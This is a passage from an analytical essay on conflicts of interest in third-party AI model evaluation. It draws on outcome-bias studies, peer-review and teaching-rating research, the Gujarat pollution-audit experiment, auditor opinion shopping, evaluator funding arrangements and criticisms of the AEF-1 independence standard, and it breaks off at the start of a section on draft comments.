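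An evaluation can be inexpensive without being shallow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost, and it treats as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test can count as good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a suggestion from France's evaluation institute for evaluators with little time or money. They should ask which decision their work will inform and what result would change it, then begin with light tests, go deeper where those turn something up, and state the limits of what they did. An evaluator that works like this may deserve a good rating for cost. A developer can support such a rating by saying what the evaluator covered, what it left out, and whether the omissions mattered for the decision.

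## How a welcome or unwelcome verdict colours the rating

A developer usually rates an evaluator after seeing the verdict, and people find it hard to judge work without being influenced by its outcome. Psychologists call this outcome bias. A developer shows this bias when it rates an evaluator by whether the verdict was welcome instead of by the quality of the work.

A developer may give a careful evaluator a low rating because the verdict was harsh. It may also praise an evaluator it thinks is poor, either because the verdict was mild or because it expects the same people to examine its next model and wants to stay on good terms with them. Someone who sees only the ratings can't tell this praise from sincere praise.

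### Outcome bias in people with nothing at stake

Baron and Hershey's classic 1988 experiment on outcome bias had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it with 692 people recruited online. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. Everyone then rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3.

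The odds were the same in every version, but people who read about a success rated the decision 1.78 on average, and those who read about a failure rated it 0.68. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

Most participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). The size of that gap is very uncertain with so few people. Simply telling developers to disregard the verdict is therefore unlikely to work.

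The experiment used a single medical story. Whether a patient survives surgery is partly luck, but an evaluator writes its own verdict, so a developer's rating can reasonably depend on whether the verdict was correct. For example, a developer is right to think less of an evaluator that reports a model can't do something the developer has watched it do. But a company with a release at stake may not be able to tell an incorrect verdict from an unwelcome one.

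### A small model of the rating

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that

$$\text{rating} = b \times \text{quality} + c \times \text{favourability} + \text{noise}$$

Quality is how good the evaluator's work really was. Favourability is how welcome the verdict was to the developer, so a low score on a test of hacking ability may count as favourable. Both are 0 for an average evaluation, +1 for a clearly better or more welcome one, and −1 for the reverse. The weights b and c are how strongly quality and favourability affect the rating. Noise is everything else, such as the mood of the person filling in the form. With b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the ratings without noise are:

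| | Welcome verdict | Unwelcome verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Careful evaluator | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Careless evaluator | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The careless, lenient evaluator gets +0.2 and the careful, harsh one gets −0.2. This reversal happens whenever c is larger than b. The ratings still correctly rank two evaluators whose verdicts were equally welcome. But collecting more ratings would average out only the noise, not the effect of favourability.

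The ratings measure quality less well if careful evaluators tend to deliver less welcome verdicts, which is plausible because they find more problems. Let ρ be the correlation between quality and favourability, and suppose that both vary by the same amount. Ratings then rise with quality at a rate of b + cρ. If ρ is −0.6, the rate is 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0, and the ratings are unrelated to quality. If ρ is below −0.6, better evaluators get worse ratings on average.

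The equation leaves out praise that a developer gives to maintain a good relationship. A developer that expects to deal with the same evaluator again might add half a point to every rating, whatever the verdict. On a five-point form, that would push both good and mediocre evaluators towards the top mark, where nobody could tell them apart.

### How far an evaluator would soften its verdict

An evaluator that knows how developers rate can adjust its verdicts. Suppose that it makes a verdict more favourable by an amount d. Its rating rises by c × d. If each point of rating brings in k of future work, which is realistic where the developer chooses the evaluator, it gains k × c × d. It also runs a risk that someone will expose what it did. Let the expected loss from exposure be m × d²/2, where a larger m means that the risk rises faster as the evaluator softens the verdict. The evaluator's net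 gain is

$$kcd - \frac{md^2}{2}$$

A little more softening adds kc to the gain and md to the loss. The evaluator does best where these are equal, at

$$d = \frac{kc}{m}$$

With k = 2, c = 0.5 and m = 4, the best shift is 0.25. The evaluator gains 0.25 in future work and loses 0.125 to risk.

Each term corresponds to something that a reform could change:

- Ratings matter less for future work (a lower k) if somebody other than the developer selects the evaluator, or if contracts don't depend on the ratings.
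- The verdict affects the rating less (a lower c) if developers give feedback before they know the verdict, or if someone corrects the scores statistically.
- Softening becomes riskier (a higher m) if the evaluator must keep its transcripts and a second party repeats some of the tests.

Halving k or c, or doubling m, would halve the shift. The weight b doesn't appear in the formula, so making developers care more about quality would reward good work but would not reduce the temptation to soften a verdict.

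The squared term makes the penalty for slight softening close to zero, so the model predicts that every evaluator will soften a little. Real evaluators may have scruples, such as shame at signing something untrue. If these added a fixed penalty of more than 0.125 for any softening, this evaluator would do best not to soften the verdict.

However, an evaluator can often shift a verdict without writing anything false. When several scoring rules are defensible, as with METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator that wanted to please the developer could publish only the most favourable result.

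### Authors rating their reviewers

The closest experimental evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where reviewers recommend whether to accept submitted papers. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate reviews from the 2022 conference. In total, 7,740 volunteers gave 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews. Of these volunteers, 3,429 were authors rating reviews of their own papers. The others were reviewers of the same papers, the meta-reviewers who supervise reviewers, and outsiders who had not handled the papers. The authors had read the reviews of their papers but did not yet know whether the conference would accept them.

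Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended acceptance, while the other groups showed no strong trend. Those reviews might have been better, so Goldberg and colleagues looked for pairs in which the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They kept a pair only if the longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one and people other than the authors had rated the two within one point on average. In the 418 remaining pairs, authors rated the accepting review 1.41 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a randomly chosen pair, the accepting review had an 82% chance of getting the higher rating, with ties split evenly.

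Asking more specific questions did not reduce the bias. The form also asked whether the reviewer understood the paper, covered everything required, supported the review's claims and gave constructive feedback. Authors favoured accepting reviews by 0.97 to 1.28 points on these five-point questions. Relative to the length of the scale, that is at least as large a gap as on the overall question. The gap was largest on whether the review supported its claims. A developer that resents a verdict might similarly mark an evaluator down for weak evidence, so asking about evidence instead of satisfaction is not enough to avoid the bias.

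The authors had nothing to gain from this bias, because their ratings had no consequences for the reviewers and did not affect which papers the conference accepted. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) cites the bias and suggests releasing reviews in stages, so that authors can't use their ratings to retaliate.

Authors know their own papers better than anyone else, so they may have noticed mistakes that the other raters missed in reviews that recommended rejection. That could explain some of the 1.41 points. I don't expect it to explain most of them, because the gap was also large (1.15 points) on whether the feedback was constructive, which takes much less inside knowledge to judge.

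The ratings were also noisy. When two people rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better in roughly 30% of cases, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits each rating into the review's quality, the rater's general generosity and variation specific to that rating. They estimate that quality accounts for only about 31% of the variation in single ratings by authors and about 34% in those by outsiders. Asking neutral people instead of authors would therefore remove a bias but leave most of the noise.

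### Longer reviews, better ratings

Goldberg and colleagues also ran an experiment on length. They took one review of each of ten papers and made a longer version without adding information. They repeated headings, copied the summary into other boxes and pasted in the paper's abstract, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people who had not seen the originals to read either the short or the long version.

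The long versions scored 4.29 on average on the seven-point scale and the short ones 3.73, a difference of 0.56. Meta-reviewers also rated the padded versions higher, by 0.39. Among the specific questions, the difference was largest for coverage, at 0.83 on a five-point scale, although the long versions covered nothing new.

An AI evaluator could exploit this by padding its report with background and standard tables. Developers might be harder to fool than these raters, since they know the system and would recognise their own documentation. But a busy executive asked whether an evaluation was thorough may well judge by the report's length.

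### Student ratings and later learning

Unlike peer review, university teaching sometimes offers a later test of which evaluations were right, because students go on to courses that build on what they should have learned.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to professors at random in its core courses, so good students can't seek out good professors. All introductory calculus professors use the same syllabus and exams, and they divide the marking by question, so they can't give their own classes easier grades. Students must then take more advanced courses that require calculus.

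Professors with higher student ratings tended to have students who did better in the calculus course (rank correlation 0.36) but worse in later courses (rank correlation −0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may teach more closely to the exam, while experienced ones give students a broader understanding that helps them later.

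The effects on learning were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores by about 5% of a standard deviation. The evidence that the same professors help students now and harm them later is also weaker than it looks, because the estimated covariance between the two effects was not statistically significant.

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) found the same pattern at an ordinary university, Bocconi in Milan. It followed students who entered in 1998, whom Bocconi allocated at random to classes that shared a syllabus and exam questions. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse ratings, and teachers whose students got high grades in the current course got better ones. The 2014 journal version reports the same negative correlation between ratings and effectiveness.

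Braga and colleagues explain this by the effort that good teachers demand. Students have to make the effort right away but benefit later, and weaker students find it hardest. Consistent with this, ratings tracked effectiveness better in classes with more high-ability students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests that they were partly reporting how they felt. The questionnaires were anonymous so that students need not fear retaliation, but anonymity did not prevent the problem.

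A demanding AI evaluator may take up engineers' time and delay a release, while the benefit of finding a fault comes months later. If developers rate evaluators by how the process felt, they will tend to underrate the demanding ones.

### Perhaps satisfied people received better work

High ratings and welcome verdicts can go together without bias. If a model is well secured, an evaluator that understands it may rightly reach a good verdict and also earn the developer's respect. A harsh verdict isn't proof of a good evaluation, since careless evaluators can be harsh too.

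For decades, research on teaching seemed to support this reply. In 1981, Cohen pooled 68 comparisons between sections of the same course that had different instructors but a common exam. Students' ratings of their instructors had an average correlation of 0.43 with student achievement.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, showed that small studies had inflated this figure. Cohen gave every study equal weight, although some covered only five sections. Correlations from so few sections vary widely, and two studies of that size from 1953 found correlations of about 0.9 and −0.8. Journals are also more likely to publish significant results, and a small study's result is significant only if the correlation is very large. When Uttl and colleagues corrected Cohen's data for the effects of small studies, the correlation fell to 0.27, so ratings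 would explain about 7% of the variation in achievement. Their own meta-analysis, from a new search of the literature, found no significant correlation. Clayson's 2009 meta-analysis, *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, had already found that weighting studies by size lowered the average correlation from 0.33 to 0.13.

Exam results don't capture everything that a good teacher does. *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors* (2014), which matches Bocconi's records with tax data, finds that good teaching matters more for students' careers than for their academic performance. Even so, the teaching evidence gives little reason to assume that satisfied people got better work, though their comments can still be useful. Uttl and colleagues object to using ratings to hire, promote or fire professors, but consider it uncontroversial to give professors the ratings as feedback. Similarly,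 an evaluator could learn from a developer's complaint about a broken tool even if the developer's overall score meant nothing.

### Separating good work from lenient work

A study can separate quality from leniency only if it has a measure of quality that doesn't come from the person who received the verdict. NeurIPS used disinterested raters for this, and the teaching studies used later grades together with random assignment. Researchers could adapt several such designs to AI evaluation.

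A developer could test whether ratings of evaluators measure quality by training a model with hidden faults, having several evaluators examine it, and asking staff who don't know what the faults are to rate the evaluators. If the ratings rose with the number of faults each evaluator found, they would be measuring quality. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier study that used a similar method in peer review. Researchers wrote a fictitious manuscript with deliberate flaws and sent it out for review, and editors' ratings of the reviews were somewhat correlated with how many flaws the reviewers had reported.

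Aiyer and colleagues mention an experiment that gave peer reviewers two versions of a fabricated manuscript, identical except that one had positive results and the other had null results. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version. Researchers could also have engineers from various AI companies rate two versions of an evaluation report with the same methods, one with a reassuring verdict and the other with an alarming one. The difference between their ratings would estimate c, at least for people rating a report on another company's model. They would probably care more about a report on their own company's model.

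A second party could repeat a sample of the tests from real evaluations and compare the errors it finds with the developer's rating. This would be slower and more expensive than an experiment with forged reports, but it would show how developers behave when they have something to lose.

### A few companies and a few evaluators

NeurIPS authors and university students rate in large numbers and usually have no continuing business with the people they rate, whereas a handful of AI developers deal repeatedly with a handful of evaluators. An evaluator with three clients could probably guess which one wrote an anonymous complaint, and each client knows it may deal with the evaluator again. NeurIPS attached no consequences to the ratings, and Bocconi used anonymity to remove the fear of retaliation, so neither study could measure how much people inflate ratings to protect a continuing relationship.

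The verdict could also affect developers' ratings less than it affects authors' ratings. Authors want their papers accepted, and they gain little from a reviewer's reputation for toughness. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims gains more from an evaluator known to criticise its clients, so it may tolerate some harsh findings. Its tolerance presumably depends on whether a finding would embarrass it or give it a reason to cancel the release.

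Averaging removes less of the noise when few developers give ratings. Four developers took part in METR's pilot study of internal agents. If four developers rated each evaluator, and their ratings were as noisy as those of NeurIPS authors, quality would account for about 64% of the variation in evaluators' average ratings. This calculation assumes the developers' errors are independent and ignores any shared preference for welcome verdicts, so the true share could be much lower.

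AI evaluation also lacks the random assignment and later exams that made the teaching studies possible. Developers choose their evaluators, and a company that expects trouble may choose a lenient one. An accident after release can reveal a fault that the evaluator missed, but accidents are rare, and a dangerous model may cause none for a long time. Judging evaluators by accidents would also be another form of outcome bias, because an evaluator with four days of access might miss a fault that nobody could have found in that time.

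## When the developer chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer can rate an evaluator without filling in a form. If it liked the work, or the verdict, it can hire the evaluator again, and if it didn't, it can hire someone else. By choosing, the developer rates the evaluator against its competitors. The choice usually matters more to the evaluator than any score, because an evaluator with only three clients may not survive losing one.

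Rehiring decisions are also harder than feedback forms to protect from outcome bias. Whoever designs a form can collect the answers before the developer learns the verdict, but a company deciding whom to hire usually knows the last verdict. It might give an evaluator top marks for method and never hire it again. In the earlier rating model, an evaluator has a reason to be lenient only if better ratings bring in work, whereas a rehiring decision directly determines whether it gets more work.

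### Picking the most lenient of several honest evaluators

A developer's freedom to choose can tilt verdicts even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that several evaluators estimate the same risk. Each estimate equals the true risk plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the developer picks an evaluator blindly, the expected error is zero. If it sees all n estimates and uses the most lenient, the expected shift in its favour is

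$$\sigma \, n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

Here x is an evaluator's error in the lenient direction, in standard deviations; φ(x) is the normal density at x; and Φ(x) is the probability that another evaluator is less lenient. The formula weights each possible error by the probability that all n − 1 other evaluators are less lenient, then multiplies by n because any of the n evaluators could be chosen.

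For example, suppose a model's true risk score is 60, evaluators' estimates have a standard deviation of 10, and a score of 50 or more requires extra safeguards.

| Evaluators to choose from | Shift in standard deviations | Average score used | Chance of escaping the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 54.4 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 51.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 48.4 | 58% |
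| 10 | 1.54 | 44.6 | 82% |

When a developer can choose among five evaluators, a model that needs the safeguards will more often than not go without them. The chosen evaluator will have done nothing wrong, so an investigator who examined it would find no misconduct.

The full effect requires the developer to see the verdicts before deciding which to use. For example, it could commission five evaluations under contracts that require its approval for publication, then approve only one. More often, a developer would know only how evaluators had judged earlier models, so only lasting differences between evaluators would matter, such as a stricter scoring rule. If half of the variance in verdicts comes from lasting differences and half from luck, hiring whichever of three evaluators was most lenient last time shifts the next verdict by about 0.42 standard deviations, rather than the full 0.85.

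The shift is also smaller if evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the most lenient of three estimates averages about 0.60 standard deviations below the truth. But no choice of evaluator would remove the errors they share.

### Changing who chooses and pays: the Gujarat experiment

The calculation assumes honest evaluators. Evaluators who know that clients prefer leniency may also change their behaviour, and the best evidence on this comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which they choose and pay. The firm visits three times to measure emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the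 Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Under the old system's formal safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

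The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, moved to the new arrangement. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not when one would happen.
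4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so that the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than a perfect record. Auditors under the new arrangement were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to make such a false report.

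Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms under each system's incentives and found that the improvement in truthfulness held, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers also measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits, and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

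The experiment cannot show which of the four parts produced the effect, because every plant in the new arrangement got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Accuracy pay began a year later, but for everyone in the new arrangement at once, so the evidence that it helped separately is not experimental. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. Back-checks alone would be weak because a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get rehired. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

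The results may not carry over fully to AI. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney ten days later, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Gujarat could also close a plant for failing to submit an audit, yet about three in ten plants submitted none in a typical year, partly because of disputes over whether they had to. A developer that has only made a voluntary promise to work with evaluators could refuse one assigned to it.

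### Vehicle tests, credit ratings and changes of auditor

A larger market, with more evaluators competing for work, could make the problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American stations. Car owners choose the station and want to pass. Stations with more local competitors passed considerably more cars, and were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. The study was not an experiment, so something else about competitive areas may explain part of the difference, but the risk of losing customers is a plausible reason for the leniency. Bennett and colleagues expect this effect especially where rules restrict competition on price, because stations then have to compete in other ways.

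Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because companies that issue bonds often pay the agency that rates them, while some agencies charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared the ratings one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake. Differences between the companies can't explain the gap, since both agencies rated the same ones. A general difference in method could explain a constant gap, but it would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the business at stake.

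They also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and that the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. A better-informed judgement inside an organisation doesn't help the public if another team decides the rating.

Companies can also shop for an opinion by changing auditors. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that to test whether this works, researchers should compare the opinion a company gets after switching with the one it would have got if it had stayed. Earlier research had seemed to show that switching doesn't work, because companies that switched did not get better opinions afterwards. But a company in growing trouble might have got an even worse opinion from its old auditor.

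Lennox therefore used a statistical model of British companies' audit opinions to predict what opinion each company would have received if it had switched auditors instead of staying, or stayed instead of switching. In both groups, the opposite choice would have led to unfavourable opinions more often. Lennox concluded that companies successfully shop for opinions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat because it depends on how well the model predicts opinions that no auditor ever gave. But it does show why a developer's loyalty to one evaluator is not reassuring in itself, since the developer may have stayed because it expected a harsher verdict elsewhere.

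### Reputation as a restraint

Being lenient can also hurt an evaluator. If everyone learns that it approves anything, its approval becomes worthless, even to developers who want to reassure the public.

A Japanese case shows that clients care about their auditor's reputation. ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, audited the cosmetics company Kanebo while its managers were committing a large accounting fraud. In 2006 the financial regulator suspended the firm for two months. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of its clients left after the suspension. Lawsuits against auditors were rare in Japan at the time, so the clients probably left because of the firm's damaged reputation, not because they feared lawsuits would bankrupt it. Larger companies and those with more room to grow were more likely to leave, as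 one would expect if they needed investors' trust more.

But the clients left only after a scandal became public. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, also had a reputation to protect, yet it failed to act on signs of fraud while earning millions in consulting fees from Enron. In Gujarat, the plants paying for the audits wanted lenient ones and the regulator barely read them, so an auditor with a bad reputation among experts could still have a good one among customers. Reputation restrains an evaluator best when the people who rely on its verdicts can discover its mistakes and influence whether it gets more work.

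AI evaluators are partly in that position. Journalists, researchers and other evaluators read their reports closely, and a well-known evaluator caught flattering a developer would embarrass both of them. But a hidden fault in a model may take years to appear, or never appear, and confidential evidence makes it harder for critics to show that the evaluator should have found it.

### Who pays AI evaluators

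As developers made plans to bring evaluators inside, it remained unclear who should pay for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers. It uses free tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company that stopped providing tokens would disrupt this other work as well as the evaluation of its own models. Refusing payment still removes the most obvious problem, because no developer can raise or cut METR's fee.

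SecureBio decides case by case whether to ask a company to cover the cost of an assessment or to take no money from it, and it states the arrangement in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. That rule is sensible but doesn't address the most important incentive, which is the prospect of being hired again. Even when the fee is the same for any verdict, the evaluator may expect a second contract only if the developer welcomed the first verdict.

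Accenture has a larger conflict of interest. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly and is also its commercial partner. When they expanded the partnership in December 2025, they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. An evaluator with this kind of tie might worry much more about the partnership than about its evaluation fee. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluation brings in $1 million and a partnership is worth $50 million. If a harsh verdict reduced the chance of keeping the partnership by three percentage points, the expected loss would be $1.5 million, more than the whole fee.

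That doesn't show that Accenture has softened or would soften a verdict. A big consultancy also has many other clients, so it can more easily afford to lose an evaluation contract than a small nonprofit. But accountants have faced this problem too, and US law now restricts which other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, wants a similar limit for embedded evaluators. Its open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories. They say embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. An embedded evaluator with a partnership like Accenture's would fail the second condition. The signatories would allow a developer to pay an ordinary fee, but they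 also ask for funding arrangements that make evaluators confident they will stay funded after an unflattering conclusion. A developer that both chooses and pays an evaluator would find it hard to provide that confidence.

### A common fund

Developers could pay into a fund that chooses the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which they say is in the same range as the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund.

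An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods, and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

This plan has two of the four parts of the Gujarat experiment, outside selection and central payment. It doesn't include back-checks or pay for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie do call for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person must approve important decisions, but that is a much weaker check than a second measurement. If the people running the fund judged assessors mainly by how smoothly their work went, an assessor could still advance by being easy to work with.

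The fund would also need protection from its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, assemble the founding members and provide the first money. A company angry about a verdict could stop contributing unless it had committed to several years of funding, and competitors might quietly agree that harsh assessments benefit nobody. Developers would still control access to their models and staff, so a developer could make little effort to help the assessor the fund chose.

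Such a fund would arguably make developers' feedback more useful. Currently, a developer that thinks an evaluator is incompetent can stop hiring it. If the fund chose the evaluator, the developer would have to explain what was wrong, and the fund could compare the complaint with those of other companies and with the evaluator's records.

### What AEF-1 requires

No such fund pays for the evaluations described so far, so evaluators mostly rely on standards and disclosure to show their independence. The Forum published its standard AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR and SecureBio have also adopted the standard, which SecureBio helped to write. So the evaluators largely wrote the rules they use to show their own independence, much as OpenAI did with its playbook on methods.

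AEF-1 requires that the developer does not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers specific ties, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. SecureBio says the standard also requires analytic autonomy, and interprets this as the right to choose its own methods and control how it analyses and writes up the evidence.

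The standard therefore forbids some ties but allows others if evaluators disclose them. For example, a developer may pay for an evaluation as long as readers can find out that it did.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

On 28 November, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's twelve members are too entangled with the AI industry to count as independent. He mapped connections between AI companies, wealthy investors, the charities these investors fund, and the evaluators those charities fund. He also pointed to people who have moved between these organisations, such as the chief executive of Guidelight, who once advised OpenAI on policy. He asked readers to imagine the same pattern with oil companies and a self-described independent pollution monitor.

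The map shows connections, and Bak-Coleman says his point is about this structure and how the public will perceive it, not about anyone's intentions. He doesn't show that a donor changed a verdict. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in an AI company might want mild verdicts, but many of these charities give because they fear AI will cause a catastrophe, and they might welcome alarming verdicts. Either bias would be a reason to disclose the donor's interests. METR's policy is to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less, and Bak-Coleman thinks many outsiders would.

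People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He answered on 3 December with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which made five criticisms of the standard.

His first objection is that the checklist misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The wording supports him, since the question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman notes that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and that METR could still answer "No". METR disclosed the talks in the disclosures section of its own report, which is his source. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers such talks, but the specific question doesn't, so a reader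 who looked only at the checklist would be misled. AEF-1 could fix this by adding one question.

The second concerns competitors. AEF-1 says that the system provider must not control the evaluator, but that sentence doesn't rule out control by a rival. Bak-Coleman is right about this sentence too, though he acknowledges that another clause requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's equity stake. His example is Goodfire, which is working for OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He says that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the case illustrates the gap but doesn't prove any harm. A rival's influence would be more likely to make a verdict too harsh than too lenient.

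He also objects that the standard is too relaxed about family and friends. In his fictional example, an evaluator has given his shares in a developer to his sister, and their father has invested in the developer and funds the evaluator through a charity. He argues that no specific question would reveal either tie. Even if he is right, both are plainly potential conflicts of interest, and it would be hard to argue that the general duty to disclose doesn't cover them. The weakness of that duty is that the evaluator itself decides what is relevant.

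The same answer applies to his complaint that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that took the general duty seriously would disclose a major donor's large holding, but one that wanted to keep it private could say the donor had nothing to do with the evaluation, and outsiders might never learn of the stake.

His remaining criticism is that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence that the prospect of future access has on current evaluations. This is the most serious of the five, and better wording would not solve it. Every evaluator that hopes to return has this conflict, so disclosing it would not help readers distinguish one evaluator from another. Reducing it would mean changing who decides whether the evaluator returns, or at least making the developer account for its decision.

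### Disclosing why an evaluator left

American securities law takes the second approach with auditors. When a listed company's auditor resigns, declines to continue or is dismissed, the company must file a public notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days. In it, the company must say which of these happened and whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained an adverse or qualified opinion. It must also describe any disagreement over accounting principles, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if it had gone unresolved, even if the two sides did resolve it.

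The company must then ask the former auditor for a letter to the SEC saying whether it agrees with this account and, if not, where it disagrees. The letter also becomes public. Another part of the rule targets opinion shopping. If, before hiring the new auditor, the company consulted it about how to treat a particular transaction or what opinion it might give, the company may have to disclose what they discussed.

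The rule makes the sequence of events visible and lets the auditor correct the company's account of it. It doesn't stop the company from dismissing an auditor or require the company to give its reason.

An equivalent for AI would need a different trigger, because developers seldom dismiss evaluators and most engagements end after weeks or months. A developer could publish a notice whenever it cancelled an evaluation, replaced an evaluator, or declined an evaluator's offer to continue, and evaluators could do the same when they withdrew. The notice would cover disagreements about method, scope, time, access and redactions, and the evaluator would add its own letter.

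Such a notice might show that a developer let an engagement lapse in March, just after the evaluator found the developer's safeguards inadequate. It might also show that the two had disagreed about how many attempts to allow per task, and that in February the developer had asked the next evaluator how it scored cheating. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation. But if the same developer published a similar notice after each of its next two harsh verdicts, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that it was looking for a lenient evaluator. The notices would also show when a developer had cancelled an evaluation before it produced a report, which would make it harder to commission five evaluations and use only one.

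These notices would work less well if evaluators were afraid to be frank. An evaluator that hoped for work from other developers might sign a letter saying that it agreed with everything. An auditor writes to a regulator that can punish false statements, while an AI evaluator would write only to the public and its future clients. Without a public register of evaluators and their engagements, outsiders wouldn't know when a notice was missing.

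## Access, publication and retaliation

Evaluators often have to show the developer a draft before publishing, and the developer's comments on that draft are the feedback most likely to change a verdict. Those comments can correct an embarrassing mistake or weaken a sound conclusion, and the same email may do both. Its sender may also later help decide whether to invite the evaluator back.

### What a comment identifies

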